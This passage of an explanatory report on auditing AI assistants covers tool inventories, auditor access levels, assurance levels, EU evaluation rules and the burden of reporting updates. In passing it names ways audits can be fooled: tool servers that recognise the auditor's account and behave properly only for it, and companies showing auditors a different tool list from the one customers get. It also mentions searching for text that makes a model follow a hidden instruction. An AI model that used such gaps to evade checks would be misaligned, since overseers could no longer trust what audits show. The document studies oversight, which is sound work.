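    { "name": "tool:create_event:definition_hash", "value": "9f2c41d0" },
    { "name": "tool:create_event:token_scope", "value": "events.write" }
  ]
}
```

The first fields are part of the format and record that the service requires a login, that data crosses a trust boundary (here, from the company's own systems to someone else's), and that personal data flows both ways. The two entries under `properties` use a general-purpose field to record the tool definition and the scope of its credential. The names of these entries are invented, and two companies that chose different names couldn't easily compare their bills. A shared vocabulary for tools would therefore matter more than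 another file format.

A bill like this would be most useful to companies that buy assistants. If a calendar server turned out to leak data, they could find every affected product in minutes. It would work less well for a product whose tools depend on what each user connects, though the developer could list every tool the product can offer and record separately what each session loaded. The bill's accuracy would also depend on the software or person that wrote it.

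### What access do auditors need?

Suppose an auditor asks an assistant to delete a calendar event and the event isn't deleted. The model may have declined, the host may have withheld the tool, a filter may have blocked the call, or the calendar's token may not allow deletion. The cause matters because the next model might attempt the deletion, but a token without permission to delete would still prevent it.

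*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. White-box access lets auditors examine the whole model, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training), and train it further. Outside-the-box access covers what surrounds the model, such as source code, documentation, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

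Casper and colleagues argue that black-box tests can't separate a system's components, as in the calendar example, and can cover only a tiny share of possible inputs, so rare failures go unnoticed. A developer who knows the tests can also correct the behaviour in those cases without fixing the underlying flaw. This problem could be worse with tools, because a server can identify the auditor's account and work properly for that account alone.

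Outside-the-box access is usually the most valuable kind for auditing tools. The model's weights don't show what a calendar server does with Ana's appointments, but an auditor may be able to find out in an afternoon by reading the server's code and settings. White-box access is more useful for studying the model's propensities. An auditor with the weights can search much more efficiently for text that makes the model follow a hidden instruction, and can check whether further training brings out abilities that the released version doesn't display.

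While lobbying on the draft AI Act in 2021, Google took the opposite view, claiming that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, such as auditing the system's inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this unsubstantiated. Google had a point about running systems, though, since source code can't show how a particular server is configured. This is a good reason to give auditors test accounts and logs as well as the code, rather than to withhold the code.

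The EU's Code gives evaluators access, where appropriate, to the model's internal activity, its reasoning and the version with the fewest safeguards. They also get information such as the system prompt. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and the tests must match the way people are expected to use the model, including its tools. Signatories must bring in independent evaluators unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or they can't find anyone qualified. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test runs without permission. The Code doesn't expressly include the code of tool servers or the logs of real use in this access, so an evaluator who wanted them would have to argue that they count as "other technical details".

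#### AI Assurance Levels

Because access varies so much, two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this difference. Auditors at the lower levels rely more on what the company tells them and mainly describe one system, while those at the higher levels assume less and examine the whole organisation.

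Level 1 corresponds to the best current practice, and the proposal recommends it as a baseline for frontier AI. Level 2 gives auditors more non-public information and is the near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Levels 3 and 4 aren't yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, such as showing the auditor one list of tools and giving its customers' assistants another.

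Brundage and colleagues also want audits to cover systems that a company uses only internally. The Irregular incidents support this, since an audit limited to released products would have missed test environments for unreleased models.

Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI systems and would benefit from more demand for audits. This doesn't justify rejecting the proposal, but it makes evidence of what auditors find at each level more important. One way to get that evidence would be to plant a few undeclared tools in a test product and count how many each kind of audit detects.

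### Trade secrets, security and frequent updates

Developers' main objection is that tool definitions and system prompts contain commercial secrets. Confidential filing largely answers this, because a competitor can't copy a prompt that only the AI Office has read. For especially sensitive material, Brundage and colleagues suggest that a few members of the audit team read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full audit report can then go to the company's board and in some cases to a regulator, while everyone else gets a summary or a redacted version.

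A drawback of confidential filing is that the people whose data the tools handle still see only the summary. A regulator can compare a confidential definition with a public help page, but only if its staff understand schemas and have time to read them. A tool's name and effects need less protection because developers already disclose them when they submit a connector to a directory.

Security is sometimes a better argument for secrecy. A complete record of an assistant's tools, network rules and credentials would help an attacker, and a regulator that collected such records from every developer would be an obvious target. Developers can leave passwords and tokens out of these records, since an auditor only needs to know what a token permits. Casper and colleagues describe a further safeguard for models, in which auditors can run any test through an interface that prevents them from copying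 the weights. Developers could offer similar access to their tools' code.

The burden of reporting updates is a more serious objection. In Ameur and colleagues' pilot, 39 MCP servers changed the input schemas of existing tools 1,197 times in about 21 months, or roughly 1.5 times per server per month. If the law required an update for every change, a company with ten such servers would have to file about 15 a month. Under the Code's six-month cycle, about 88 changes would build up between reports. Requiring updates only for changes that may add authority would reduce the filings to about eight a month.

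Brundage and colleagues would instead attach conditions to each finding and let it lapse automatically when a condition fails. An auditor might certify that an assistant can't send email as long as the hashes of its tool definitions and network rules stay the same. Software could check the hashes every hour and withdraw the certificate at the first mismatch. People would still review major releases and serious incidents. The scheme would also need test calls, because hashes can't detect a server that changes its behaviour while its tool definition stays the same.

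Lawmakers have mostly limited the burden by asking less of smaller companies. The EU's Code lets them write less detailed reports, and the Illinois audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. This makes sense for models, because few small companies can afford to train a frontier model. It makes much less sense for tools, because one person can write a calendar server in a weekend, and if Ana connects it to her assistant, it can read the same appointments as a server from Google.
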